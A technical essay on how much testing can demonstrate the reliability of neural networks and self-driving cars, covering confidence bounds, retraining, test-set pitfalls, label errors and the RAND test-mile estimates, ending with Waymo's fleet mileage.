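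Suppose a car encounters 100 pedestrians an hour, and its developers want retraining to add no more than 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour. Retraining may then turn a success into a dangerous failure in at most one encounter in 10^9. By the rule of three, demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes three billion encounters without a new failure, or 3 x 10^7 hours of driving, which is as long as testing the new version from scratch. If the developers rerun 10,000 randomly chosen encounters and find no new failures, their upper bound on the rate of new failures is still 300,000 times too high.

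Testers could save effort if they knew which cases an update was likely to change. Sheng and Lu checked whether flips are concentrated among the questions on which the old model had low confidence. This was largely true on MMLU-Pro, but on HumanEval low confidence predicted flips little better than chance for most updates. Retesting only the low-confidence cases would therefore miss many of the new errors.

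Developers can also train a network to avoid flips, for example by penalizing departures from the old version's answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) starts with the requirement that the flip rate be zero, or below a fixed limit, and then relaxes it into one term of the training objective. Such methods can reduce flips, but someone still has to measure how many remain on inputs not used in training.

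### Whether test hours add up across versions

Suppose ten successive versions of a detector each run for 3 x 10^6 hours without a dangerous failure. For a single unchanged detector, the total of 3 x 10^7 hours would bring the 95% upper bound down to 10^-7 per hour. With ten versions, whose failure rates are λ1 to λ10, the chance that none of them fails in t hours each is

e^(-(λ1 + λ2 + ... + λ10)t).

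The combined record therefore limits only the average of the ten failure rates to 10^-7 per hour. The version about to go into service has 3 x 10^6 hours of its own, which supports a bound of 10^-6 per hour. The combined record would look the same even if that version's failure rate were ten times the average.

Counting only the latest version's hours avoids this mistake, but frequent retraining then makes the test much harder to complete. A developer who releases a new version every month has about 730 hours to test each one. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour in that time takes about 41,000 units running around the clock. Restarting the count also gives the developer more attempts. A version exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing, but if the developer tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%.

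*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that growth models might provide confidence in a new software version of a driverless vehicle. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo, which develops driverless cars. The data contained 528 disengagements, when control passed from the automated system to the human safety driver. The researchers checked each model against the disengagements that followed and corrected for excessive optimism or pessimism. Their best estimate for the end of the period was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

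At 30 miles per hour that is about 250 hours, so the models were being used to predict an event far more frequent than the failures covered by safety targets. Zhao and colleagues consider the models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. A growth trend can continue for years even though some updates make the vehicle worse. If the latest update greatly raises the failure rate, the prediction stays the same until the next failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a follow-up to the study, considers this a greater danger for vehicles with large learned components than for other systems.

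### What a small change could preserve

Discarding all earlier test hours after every change can be too strict. If developers correct a spelling mistake in a maintenance menu and can show that the driving software is unchanged, the earlier hours still count. Earlier hours can also count for a learned component if the developers confine the change to a known set of situations.

Developers could leave the old network untouched and add a second one for wet roads with a low sun. A simple conventional program would choose between the two, using the sun's position and a rain sensor. In all other situations the old network would compute exactly what it did before, so its failure-free hours would still support a bound on its failure rate there. If wet roads with a low sun occur once in 1,000 hours and may contribute 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, the new network may fail in at most one of 10,000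 such situations. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes 30,000 different situations without a failure. If developers can seek out or stage these situations, they avoid most of the original test. If they wait for them to arise in ordinary driving, they need 3 x 10^7 hours again.

For this argument to work, the developers have to show that the choosing program is correct, that the outputs elsewhere are identical, and that they know how often the special situation occurs. They also have to show that the new network does not lead the car into situations that the old record did not cover. If they retrain the original network instead, it is very hard to show that the outputs elsewhere are identical, because retraining could change them anywhere.

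Developers can also store the sensor data from the earlier test and replay it to the retrained network, much faster than real time. If the network handles all of it correctly, those hours count as failure-free testing of the new version, provided the developers kept the recordings out of training and did not use them to choose between versions. Replay also works only if the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs. If the new version detects a pedestrian half a second later, the car brakes later, and the recording does not contain the images that would follow.

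Zhao and colleagues mention a third possibility. The overall failure rate might stay nearly constant while the network changes if the vehicle's safety depends mostly on a separate conventional safety system, such as one that brings the car to a stop. They call this a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors and the safety system may handle them less well.

According to the 2020 follow-up, relying on a trend across updates would require a sound empirical argument that every update reduces hazardous failures. Such an argument is "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". Restrictions on how the network learns might help support one, as might simulator tests before each release and regression tests, which rerun situations that earlier versions handled correctly.

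In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) object to the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it, and use Bayesian methods to give it partial weight. But their worked example covers a change of season with the vehicle's software unchanged, and they leave software updates to future work.

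## What a test set can show about a neural network

Developers of neural networks usually measure the error rate on a test set rather than count test hours. A test set is a collection of inputs kept out of training and labelled with the right answers. The labels are the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. The test estimates the probability of misclassification per random input, a term used in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). This is the chance that the network gets the next input wrong when each kind of input is as common as in real use. Mathematically, it is a probability of failure on demand, with each input as one demand.

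The rule of three therefore applies to images as well as hours. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has a validation set of 50,000 images. If a network classified all of them correctly, and they were a random sample of the images it would process in use, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 3.0/50,000, or 6 x 10^-5 errors per image. With five errors, the bound would rise to 2.1 x 10^-4. A network that processes ten images a second and makes 6 x 10^-5 errors per image makes about two errors an hour. Not all of these would be hazardous failures, because many errors endanger nobody and the rest of the system may correct others.

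This calculation does not depend on the number of possible images. A random sample of 50,000 images supports the same bound whether the camera has a thousand pixels or ten million. Dong and colleagues write that purely statistical methods need large samples because the space of possible images is so large. The size of the space instead makes it hard to tell whether the sample is random.

### Two formulas for the sample size

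Learning theory, the mathematical study of how trained models perform on new data, often uses a formula that asks for far more samples. Hoeffding's inequality states that the error rate measured on n random samples falls short of the true rate by ε or more with a probability of at most

e^(-2nε^2).

Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε^2).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The two formulas then require the following numbers of samples:

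| Upper bound on errors per image | Samples needed if the network makes no errors | Samples needed by Hoeffding's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 150 million |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Both formulas are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality can be too loose to be useful when the error rate is low. Suppose a network's true error rate is 10^-4 and a tester runs 30,000 images. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 - 10^-4)^30,000, or about 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of e^(-0.0006), or 99.94%, for the same chance.

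Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it has to hold for every possible error rate. The measured rate varies most from one sample to the next when a network is wrong half the time. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 - p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of test examples, which is 50 times smaller at p = 10^-4 than at p = 0.5. Hoeffding's formula always allows for the variation at p = 0.5. This makes little difference for a network that gets 10% of 50,000 images wrong. Hoeffding gives an upper bound of 10.5%, and a calculation with the actual variation gives 10.2%. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) note in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that the margin between the measured error and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the test error is almost zero, and to 1/√n in general.

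Three million test images are enough to support a target failure rate of 10^-6, provided that the network makes no errors on them and that they are independent, correctly labelled, new to the developers and typical of real use. Someone who claims that this target requires trillions of images has probably used the wrong formula.

### Choosing a network with the test set

Developers often train many versions of a network and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose they train 200 versions, each with a true error rate of 10^-4, and test all of them on the same 50,000 images. Each version makes five errors on average and has a 0.7% chance of making none. If the versions err independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The developers would then report an upper bound of 6 x 10^-5 on the error rate of a network whose true rate is 10^-4.

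Testers can correct for this. If they choose among k candidates and the winner makes no errors, the upper bound is

ln(k/δ) / n.

For 200 candidates and 50,000 images this is 1.7 x 10^-4, nearly three times the uncorrected bound.

The correction is much larger if the developers look at each result before they build the next version. Suppose they learn from each test only whether the new version did better than the last one. After 100 rounds, they could end up with any of 2^100 networks, depending on the results. Setting k to 2^100 raises the bound to 1.4 x 10^-3, which is 24 times the uncorrected one. Researchers have compared networks on the ImageNet validation images for more than ten years, so a perfect score there would support a much weaker bound than 6 x 10^-5.

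In 2020 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, addressed this problem in a joint report on neural networks with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autopilots. The follow-up, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls the first report's wording on this step "somewhat misleading". It says developers should compare versions in an earlier phase, without the test set. They may still evaluate several models on the test set, but they have to control this carefully or they lose the performance guarantee.

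Cima and colleagues also warn that a guarantee obtained in the laboratory may not hold on the aircraft. Developers often compress a network so that it runs on the onboard computer, and the compressed version is a different function from the one they tested. Developers can avoid this problem by running the test set on the final version, on the hardware it will use.

### Bounds computed from the training data

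A test set uses up labelled data that could have improved the network. Developers typically reserve 10% to 35% of their data for testing, according to Picard-Weibel and colleagues. Generalisation bounds are an attempt to avoid setting this data aside. They are formulas for calculating an upper limit on a network's error rate on new inputs from its error rate on the training data.

Training is itself a choice among an enormous number of candidates. A network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. If the network makes no errors on 50,000 training images, the formula for choosing among k candidates gives an upper bound of more than 400 errors per image, although no network can make more than one. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the tightness of such a bound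 depends on the number of examples, the size of the set of possible models and the confidence level.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of possible networks with a measure of how much the training data narrowed the choice. Before seeing the data, the developers pick a probability distribution over networks, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior. The bound includes a penalty for the distance between the two, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If one in a million networks drawn from the prior performs well, and training narrows the distribution to just those networks, the KL divergence is ln(10^6), or about 14.

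One such bound, which goes back to the mathematician Olivier Catoni, limits the average error rate on new data to

R + λKL + λ ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

Here R is the average error rate on the n training examples, and λ is a positive number that the developers fix in advance. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider a case with two possible networks and 500 examples. The first network makes no errors on the examples, and the second is wrong half the time. The prior gives both the same probability, so KL is about ln 2 once training has selected the first. With λ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0 + 0.007 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.062, or 6.2%. The simple correction for choosing between two candidates gives a bound of 0.74% from the same data.

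Catoni's bound is looser because it has the same weakness as Hoeffding's formula. Even if R and KL are both zero, the best choice of λ gives √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is Hoeffding's margin. The bound therefore cannot reach 10^-6 with fewer than 1.5 trillion examples, whatever the training result.

Other PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the square root but introduce extra factors, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). When a network makes no training errors, the best of these bounds are slightly above KL/n, which is about 2% for 50,000 examples and a KL of 1,000. According to the paper, the best current bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary test set.

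Researchers have obtained their tightest PAC-Bayes bounds by training the prior on one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that these bounds are usually close to what a developer would get by training only on the first part and using the second as a test set. They also prove, for a wide range of PAC-Bayes bounds, that a good guarantee is possible only if the prior already gives substantial probability to networks that make few errors. In practice, finding such networks takes training data.

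Even a perfect generalisation bound would help little with a strict target. At best it would let developers count every training example as a test example. If they normally reserve 10% of their data for testing, this would give them ten times as many test examples. A developer with 50,000 test images would need 60 times as many to reach the three million required to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-6.

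EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect and two partners for the agency, examined generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the gap between a network's performance on known data and on new data. It applied them to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and keeping drones clear of other aircraft. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. The study also warns that some measures based on the magnitude of a network's parameters are misleading, because networks that score better on them do worse on new data.

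How precise a test must be depends on the target. The study aimed for a word error rate of 10% in transcription and an accuracy of 95% in damage detection. A margin of 0.1% is small compared with these targets, but it is a thousand times too large for a target of 10^-6. Generalisation bounds can give developers some confidence that a network has not merely memorised its training data, but they do not reduce the number of test images needed to demonstrate a very low error rate.

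### A million frames are not a million samples

Dong and colleagues' definition assumes independent inputs, but successive camera images are not independent.

Suppose developers test a network that locates the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They record 30 landings at each of 100 airports. Each landing lasts a minute and the camera takes six images a second, so the 50 hours of recordings contain 1.08 million images. The network makes no errors. The upper bound at 95% confidence depends on what the developers count as one sample:

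| Unit | Number in the test | Upper bound on the share of units with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1,080,000 | 2.8 x 10^-6 |
| Three-second stretch | 60,000 | 5 x 10^-5 |
| Landing | 3,000 | 10^-3 |
| Airport | 100 | 3 x 10^-2 |

The right unit depends on what causes the errors. Glare from a wet surface may cause errors for three seconds, haze for a whole landing, and unusual runway markings on every landing at one airport. If pilots will use the network at airports outside the test, the results are compatible with a weakness that affects 3% of those airports. More images from the first 100 airports would not lower that figure. If the developers restrict the network to the 100 airports they tested, they can ignore the last row.

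A faster camera lowers only the bound in the first row. At 30 images a second, the same 50 hours produce 5.4 million images and the bound per image falls to 5.6 x 10^-7, but the numbers of landings and airports stay the same.

When a test does produce errors, testers can measure how strongly they cluster. Suppose the images come in groups of m, and errors on two images from the same group have a correlation of ρ. The effective sample size is then

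n / (1 + (m - 1)ρ).

With 360 images per landing and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the 1.08 million images are equivalent to about 29,000 independent ones. A test without errors provides no data for estimating ρ, so the testers have to assume a value or count landings instead of images.

### Wrong labels and the test oracle

A target of 10^-6 allows one error in a million images. People who label images make mistakes much more often than that. If they get 0.1% of the labels wrong, a test set of three million images contains 3,000 wrong labels. A flawless network would disagree with all of them, so its measured error rate would be 10^-3, a thousand times the target.

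The testers can feasibly re-examine the 3,000 images on which the network and the label disagree. But they have no particular reason to re-examine the images on which the two agree, and both may be wrong on some of those. If the network repeats the annotators' mistakes on a tenth of the wrongly labelled images, its hidden error rate is 10^-4. For that rate to stay below 10^-6, the network would have to repeat fewer than one in 1,000 of the annotators' mistakes.

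Shared mistakes are likely to be more common than that. An image that is too dark or blurred for a person is often hard for a network too. The same annotators, or others with the same instructions, usually label both the training and test images. If they tend to overlook people in dark clothes at night, the network learns to ignore such people, and its test score does not drop because the test labels omit them too.

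Labelling also takes time. At 15 seconds per image, labelling three million images takes 12,500 hours, or about seven years of work for one person. A large company can afford that, and even a second set of labels. For a target of 10^-9 errors per image, each set would take one person about 7,000 years.

Some tasks have a much better oracle. In MLEAP's drone task, the network has to reproduce lookup tables that already contain the right answers. A program can compare the network's outputs with the tables entry by entry, without annotators, but no such tables exist for pedestrian detection.

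Dong and colleagues describe a way to get more tests out of each label. Earlier research had found that in real image data sets, images of different classes always differ by at least some minimum distance in their pixel values. Half this distance was typically three to seven times larger than the small changes researchers use to test robustness. A tester can therefore alter the pixels of a labelled image slightly in thousands of ways and assume that the label still holds. It is important to compare the network's answers on the altered images with the true label, not just with its first answer, because, as Dong and colleagues note, a network that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust.

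This method measures how reliable the network is near images the testers already have. A photograph of a different street is much further from the original in pixel terms than any altered copy is, so the method provides no direct evidence about new scenes. If the original image is mislabelled, all its copies are mislabelled too.

### Situations that are missing from the test

Conditions often occur at different frequencies in a test set than in real use. Suppose a detector makes 10^-5 errors per image by day and 10^-3 at night. On a test set with 5% night images, its average error rate is about 6 x 10^-5. In a fleet that drives at night 30% of the time, it is about 3 x 10^-4, roughly five times as high. Testers who know the share of night images in both settings can correct for the difference by giving the night images more weight.

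A test set cannot show how a network will perform in a situation that the set does not contain. Suppose that cars come across a lorry lying on its side with its roof towards the traffic once in 10^6 hours, and that the network always fails dangerously when this happens. The network's rate of dangerous failures is then at least 10^-6 per hour, however well it performs the rest of the time. A test of 10^5 hours has about a 90% chance (e^(-0.1)) of missing the situation.

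If the situation does not occur during the test, the testers see 10^5 failure-free hours and calculate an upper bound of 3 x 10^-5 per hour. The bound is correct, since the true rate may well be lower. But the testers cannot tell from this result that the network cannot meet a target of 10^-7. They would need three million hours of driving to have a 95% chance of encountering the situation once.

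Rare situations also add up, just as rare faults do in a conventional program. If 100 kinds of situation each occur once in 10^7 hours, a network that fails in all of them has a failure rate of at least 10^-5 per hour. A test of 10^5 hours will reveal about one of the 100.

The usual way of making a test set hides such gaps. Developers collect a large amount of data and randomly set part of it aside for testing. A situation that never occurred during collection is missing from both the training data and the test set, so the test leaves out situations that the network had no chance to learn.

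A driving log can still give an idea of how much is missing. Bishop and Bloomfield's formula for undiscovered faults also applies to situations that the log does not yet contain. If λ is how often a kind of situation occurs per hour, new kinds turn up after t hours at an expected rate equal to the sum of

λe^(-λt)

over all kinds. The number of kinds that occur exactly once in the log is, on average, t times this sum. Dividing that number by t gives an estimate of how often new kinds will appear, which statisticians call a Good-Turing estimate.

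If 20 kinds of situation appear exactly once in a log of 10^5 hours of driving, cars will encounter a new kind about once every 5,000 hours. To keep dangerous failures in new kinds of situation below 10^-7 per hour, the network would have to fail in no more than one in 2,000 of them, despite having no training examples of them. The estimate depends on how narrowly the kinds are defined, and broad kinds can make the log look more complete than it is.

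MLEAP looked for better ways to check whether a data set is complete (covers all the operating conditions) and representative (contains them in the right proportions). The study identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties and tried the methods that seemed most applicable. None of them measured either property directly, and none could isolate the effect of even a few factors. EASA's contractors still found the methods useful for organizing an assessment, but experts had to interpret the results. The claim that a test set matches real use therefore rests partly on expert judgement, and the 95% in a confidence bound does not account for the chance that this judgement is wrong.

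Developers can also add a monitor that checks during operation whether an input resembles the data from development. Cima and colleagues consider such a match essential for any performance guarantee on new data. If a monitor recognized the overturned lorry as unusual in 99% of cases and stopped the car safely each time, the floor would fall from 10^-6 to 10^-8 per hour. But demonstrating the 99% at 95% confidence takes about 300 different encounters without a miss, and encountering that many in ordinary driving would take roughly 300 million hours. Developers who know about overturned lorries can stage the encounters, but they cannot stage situations that nobody has thought of, where the car depends most on the monitor.

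## The RAND estimates of test miles for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars use neural networks to recognize what is around them, and developers can test the complete car on public roads. The best-known estimate of how much driving it would take to demonstrate that these cars are safe comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013 the United States had 32,719 road deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

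From 2009 to 2015, Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. Human drivers average 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the record was almost no evidence about whether Google's cars were less likely than human drivers to kill someone.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the human one, to measure the rate precisely, and to show that it is 20% lower. The answers range from 275 million to 11 billion miles:

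| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths expected in the test | Miles | Years with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles | None allowed | 275 million | 12.5 |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is 1.09 | 96 | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (50% chance of success) | 43 | 5 billion | 225 |
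| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 99 | 11 billion | 518 |

The last column assumes 100 cars that drive 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet covers 100 x 24 x 365 x 25 = 21.9 million miles a year. In 2016 it would have been larger than any known fleet of self-driving cars.

### Showing that the rate is no higher than the human one

For a test without deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

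n = ln(1 - C) / ln R.

Here C is the confidence and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. With R = 1 - 1.09 x 10^-8 and C = 0.95, n is 275 million miles, the same distance the rule of three gives. Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the distance falls to 64 million miles, which would take the 100 cars about three years.

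Kalra and Paddock call the 275 million miles a lower bound, because real cars will have accidents. If the test plan allows one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

### Measuring the rate

Once deaths occur, testers can estimate the rate by dividing the number of deaths by the miles driven. If they expect x deaths, the actual number typically varies by about √x. At 95% confidence the margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. For a margin of δ, the testers therefore need

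x = (1.96/δ)^2

deaths, and x/λ miles to observe them, where λ is the death rate per mile. With δ = 0.2, x is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A margin of 5% requires about 1,500 deaths and 141 billion miles.

Measuring a death rate takes more miles when the cars are safer. If the cars had a tenth of the human death rate, testers would still need to observe 96 deaths for a 20% margin of error, which would take 88 billion miles. But a regulator may only need to know whether such cars are safer than human drivers, and that would take far fewer miles.

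### Showing an improvement

To show that cars are safer than human drivers, testers have to rule out that an equally dangerous fleet was merely lucky. They also want a good chance of success if the cars really are safer. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. Let h be the human death rate and a the cars' true rate. The required distance is

n = a x ((1.645 + z) / (h - a))^2.

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and z depends on the power. It is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80%.

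For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, a is 0.872 x 10^-8 deaths per mile and h - a is 0.218 x 10^-8. With 80% power, the calculation is:

- 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487
- 2.487 / (0.218 x 10^-8) = 1.14 x 10^9
- (1.14 x 10^9)^2 = 1.30 x 10^18
- 1.30 x 10^18 x 0.872 x 10^-8 = 1.13 x 10^10, or 11.3 billion miles.

Over that distance, human drivers average 124 deaths and the safer cars average 99. Their death count typically varies by about ten (√99), so the gap of 25 is about two and a half times the random variation. The safer cars pass if they have about 107 deaths or fewer, which happens 80% of the time.

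The formula slightly underestimates the distance needed. It uses the variation around 99 deaths even when calculating how often a fleet no better than human drivers would pass, although that fleet's deaths would vary more. Correcting this raises the distance to about 13 billion miles.

Demonstrating a smaller improvement takes far more driving, because halving the gap between the two death rates roughly quadruples the distance needed. The gap at a 5% improvement is a quarter of the gap at 20%, which multiplies the distance by 16. The cars' death rate is also 19% higher than at a 20% improvement, which raises the factor to 19 and the distance to 215 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 2,350 deaths and the safer cars about 2,230. The 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive it, although Americans drive that far in under four weeks.

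For cars much safer than human drivers, the formula gives distances that are too short. It relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when testers expect more than 30 deaths, and they would expect fewer if the cars' death rate were more than about 30% below the human rate. For cars that are 90% safer, the formula gives 70 million miles, but even cars that caused no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to show at 95% confidence that their rate is below the human one.

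Kalra and Paddock mention that a more lenient standard could shorten the test. If regulators accepted cars up to 20% more dangerous than human drivers, and the cars were really 20% safer, the gap between the cars' true failure rate and the limit would be twice as large. The same formula would then give about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion, which would still take the 100 cars 130 years to drive.

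### Injuries and crashes

Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. These events are much more frequent than deaths, so the test distances are shorter:

| What the test should show | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
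| Rate 20% lower, 80% power | 161 million miles (7.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates if the cars had no injuries or crashes over that distance. Google's fleet had already had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, two of which involved injuries. Testers who allow for crashes need tens of millions of miles, which a company with a few hundred cars could drive.

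In the System Safety mailing list discussion *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes might be a more important measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. He estimated from RAND's graph that the test would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, with the same frequency.

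A low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the crashes are no more severe than those of human drivers. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. If a self-driving car crashed half as often, but each crash were three times as likely to kill, its death rate would be 50% higher than the human one. This could happen if the car avoided most minor collisions but sometimes hit a pedestrian at full speed without braking. Crash statistics from human driving cannot rule this out, because a network makes different mistakes from a human driver.

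### Why people quote such different numbers

People often cite the RAND study without saying which calculation they mean. Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* states that driverless cars would have to drive "hundreds of billions of kilometers" to demonstrate their safety confidently. Kalra and Paddock found that distances of this size are needed for demanding goals, such as proving a 5% improvement in the death rate or measuring the rate to within 5%. To show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers, the cars would need to drive only 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death.

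Specialists have also confused the figures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* at one point describes the 5 billion miles as free of fatalities, although it also calculates that they would include about 43 deaths. If a fleet drove 5 billion miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be one-eighteenth of the human rate.

Estimates by other researchers differ mostly because they use different targets. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) estimates that 844 million miles without a failure are needed. Its target is half of a human rate of 1.42 per 100 million miles. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 422 million miles, which the paper doubles as a safety factor. The doubling is equivalent to raising the confidence from 95% to 99.75%.

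*Driving to Safety*, a web page that applies RAND's formulas to Germany, gives the country's 2019 rate as 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres. That is about 40% below the American rate of 2013, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 750 million kilometres (465 million miles) without a death to demonstrate that they match it.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a much stricter target of 10^-9 deaths per hour of driving, a figure borrowed from aviation. It estimates that demonstrating this rate would take 10^9 hours of data, or roughly 30 billion miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires three times as much, or 90 billion miles without a death. The paper puts the human rate at 10^-6 deaths per hour, which would make its target 1,000 times stricter than human driving. American statistics imply a human rate about a third as high, so the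 target is about 300 times stricter.

### Which human rate to compare with

In December 2025 engineers on the System Safety mailing list debated the RAND study again. The study's rates come directly from US government statistics, so Jones (2025) was mistaken to complain, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock did not connect their numbers to human accidents and seemed to have chosen them to fit a conclusion. A better objection is that there is no single rate for human drivers.

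Kalra and Paddock treat the rate for human drivers as exactly known, which they admit is optimistic. They suggest comparing two uncertain rates instead, which would take more miles. But random variation in the human rate hardly matters, because with 32,719 deaths in a year it is only about half a percent, far less than the 20% improvement the test is meant to detect.

Changes in the human death rate over time matter more. The American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014 and was 1.34 in 2022. A car that only matched the human drivers of 2013 would be 19% safer than the drivers of 2022. If the rate had kept falling at its earlier pace, it would have dropped by another quarter during a 12.5-year test, and cars that matched human drivers at the start would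 have been clearly worse by the end.

The choice of roads can make an even larger difference. According to Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of the fatal accidents. A car that drove only on interstates, exactly as safely as human drivers do, would seem about 50% safer than the national average. Measured against the human fatality rate on interstates, it would need about 570 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

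Koopman (2025) warned that companies have an incentive to choose baselines that make their cars look safer. They might count only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault, or compare their cars' driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. Counting only at-fault crashes can be fair if the human rate includes only such crashes too. But if this halves the human rate, the required test distance doubles.

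Koopman is also concerned that an average can hide risks to particular groups. Self-driving cars might save many of their occupants but kill more cyclists, for example. If a group accounts for a tenth of all road deaths, showing that the cars are no more dangerous to that group takes ten times as many miles as showing it for all road users, or 2.75 billion miles without a death in the group.

### What the calculation ignores

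The RAND formulas use only a car's miles and accidents, so they would give the same answer for a carefully engineered car as for one that a student built in a garage. Strigini (2025) considers it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to developers' existing confidence, since nobody would develop a car without many safety precautions. In an example he and his colleagues worked out, such prior confidence reduces the distance required without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million.

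The formulas also assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Kalra and Paddock expect developers to improve it during that time, and say this may require even more miles. Koopman notes that software updates may come every week, and completing 275 million miles between weekly updates would take about 65,000 cars driving day and night.

Ladkin (2025) defended the study against Koopman's remark that it was dated, finding nothing dated in its questions or calculations. He did regret that it mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same kind of argument for aircraft more than 20 years earlier. In his view, the study shows that counting deaths and injuries per mile is not a practical way to find out how safe autonomous cars are, and it makes no claim about how safe they are.

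### Whether a larger fleet solves the problem

Jones also called the figure of 400 years "just silly" and asked why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove one hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 625 million miles a year and reach 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Jones's arithmetic is correct, and Kalra had made a similar point. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), she wrote that 10,000 cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in six weeks. Jones also chose one of the longer tests, and his fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. The RAND study's assumption about the fleet therefore affects its estimates in years but not in miles.

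Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to argue that a car is safe enough for mass use before it is allowed. A fleet of 100 cars fits that question, but 100,000 cars on public roads are already in mass use. He compared this with aviation, where the FAA can see from past records that most large airliners have had few accidents. When the FAA certifies a new type, it has to judge whether that type will do as well or is one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

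If a developer runs a very large fleet with trained safety drivers ready to take over, a test without deaths shows only that the car and its driver are safe together. To learn how safe the car is alone, the developer has to work out what would have happened each time the driver intervened, and those judgements can be wrong. Without safety drivers, the public bears the risk of the test. Jones's 100,000 cars would have about seven deaths a year if they were as safe as human drivers, and about 68, or one every five days, if they were ten times as dangerous.

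## What large fleets have been able to show in service

Waymo runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The fleet adds over 4 million miles a week, so the total was probably about 325 million by early October.

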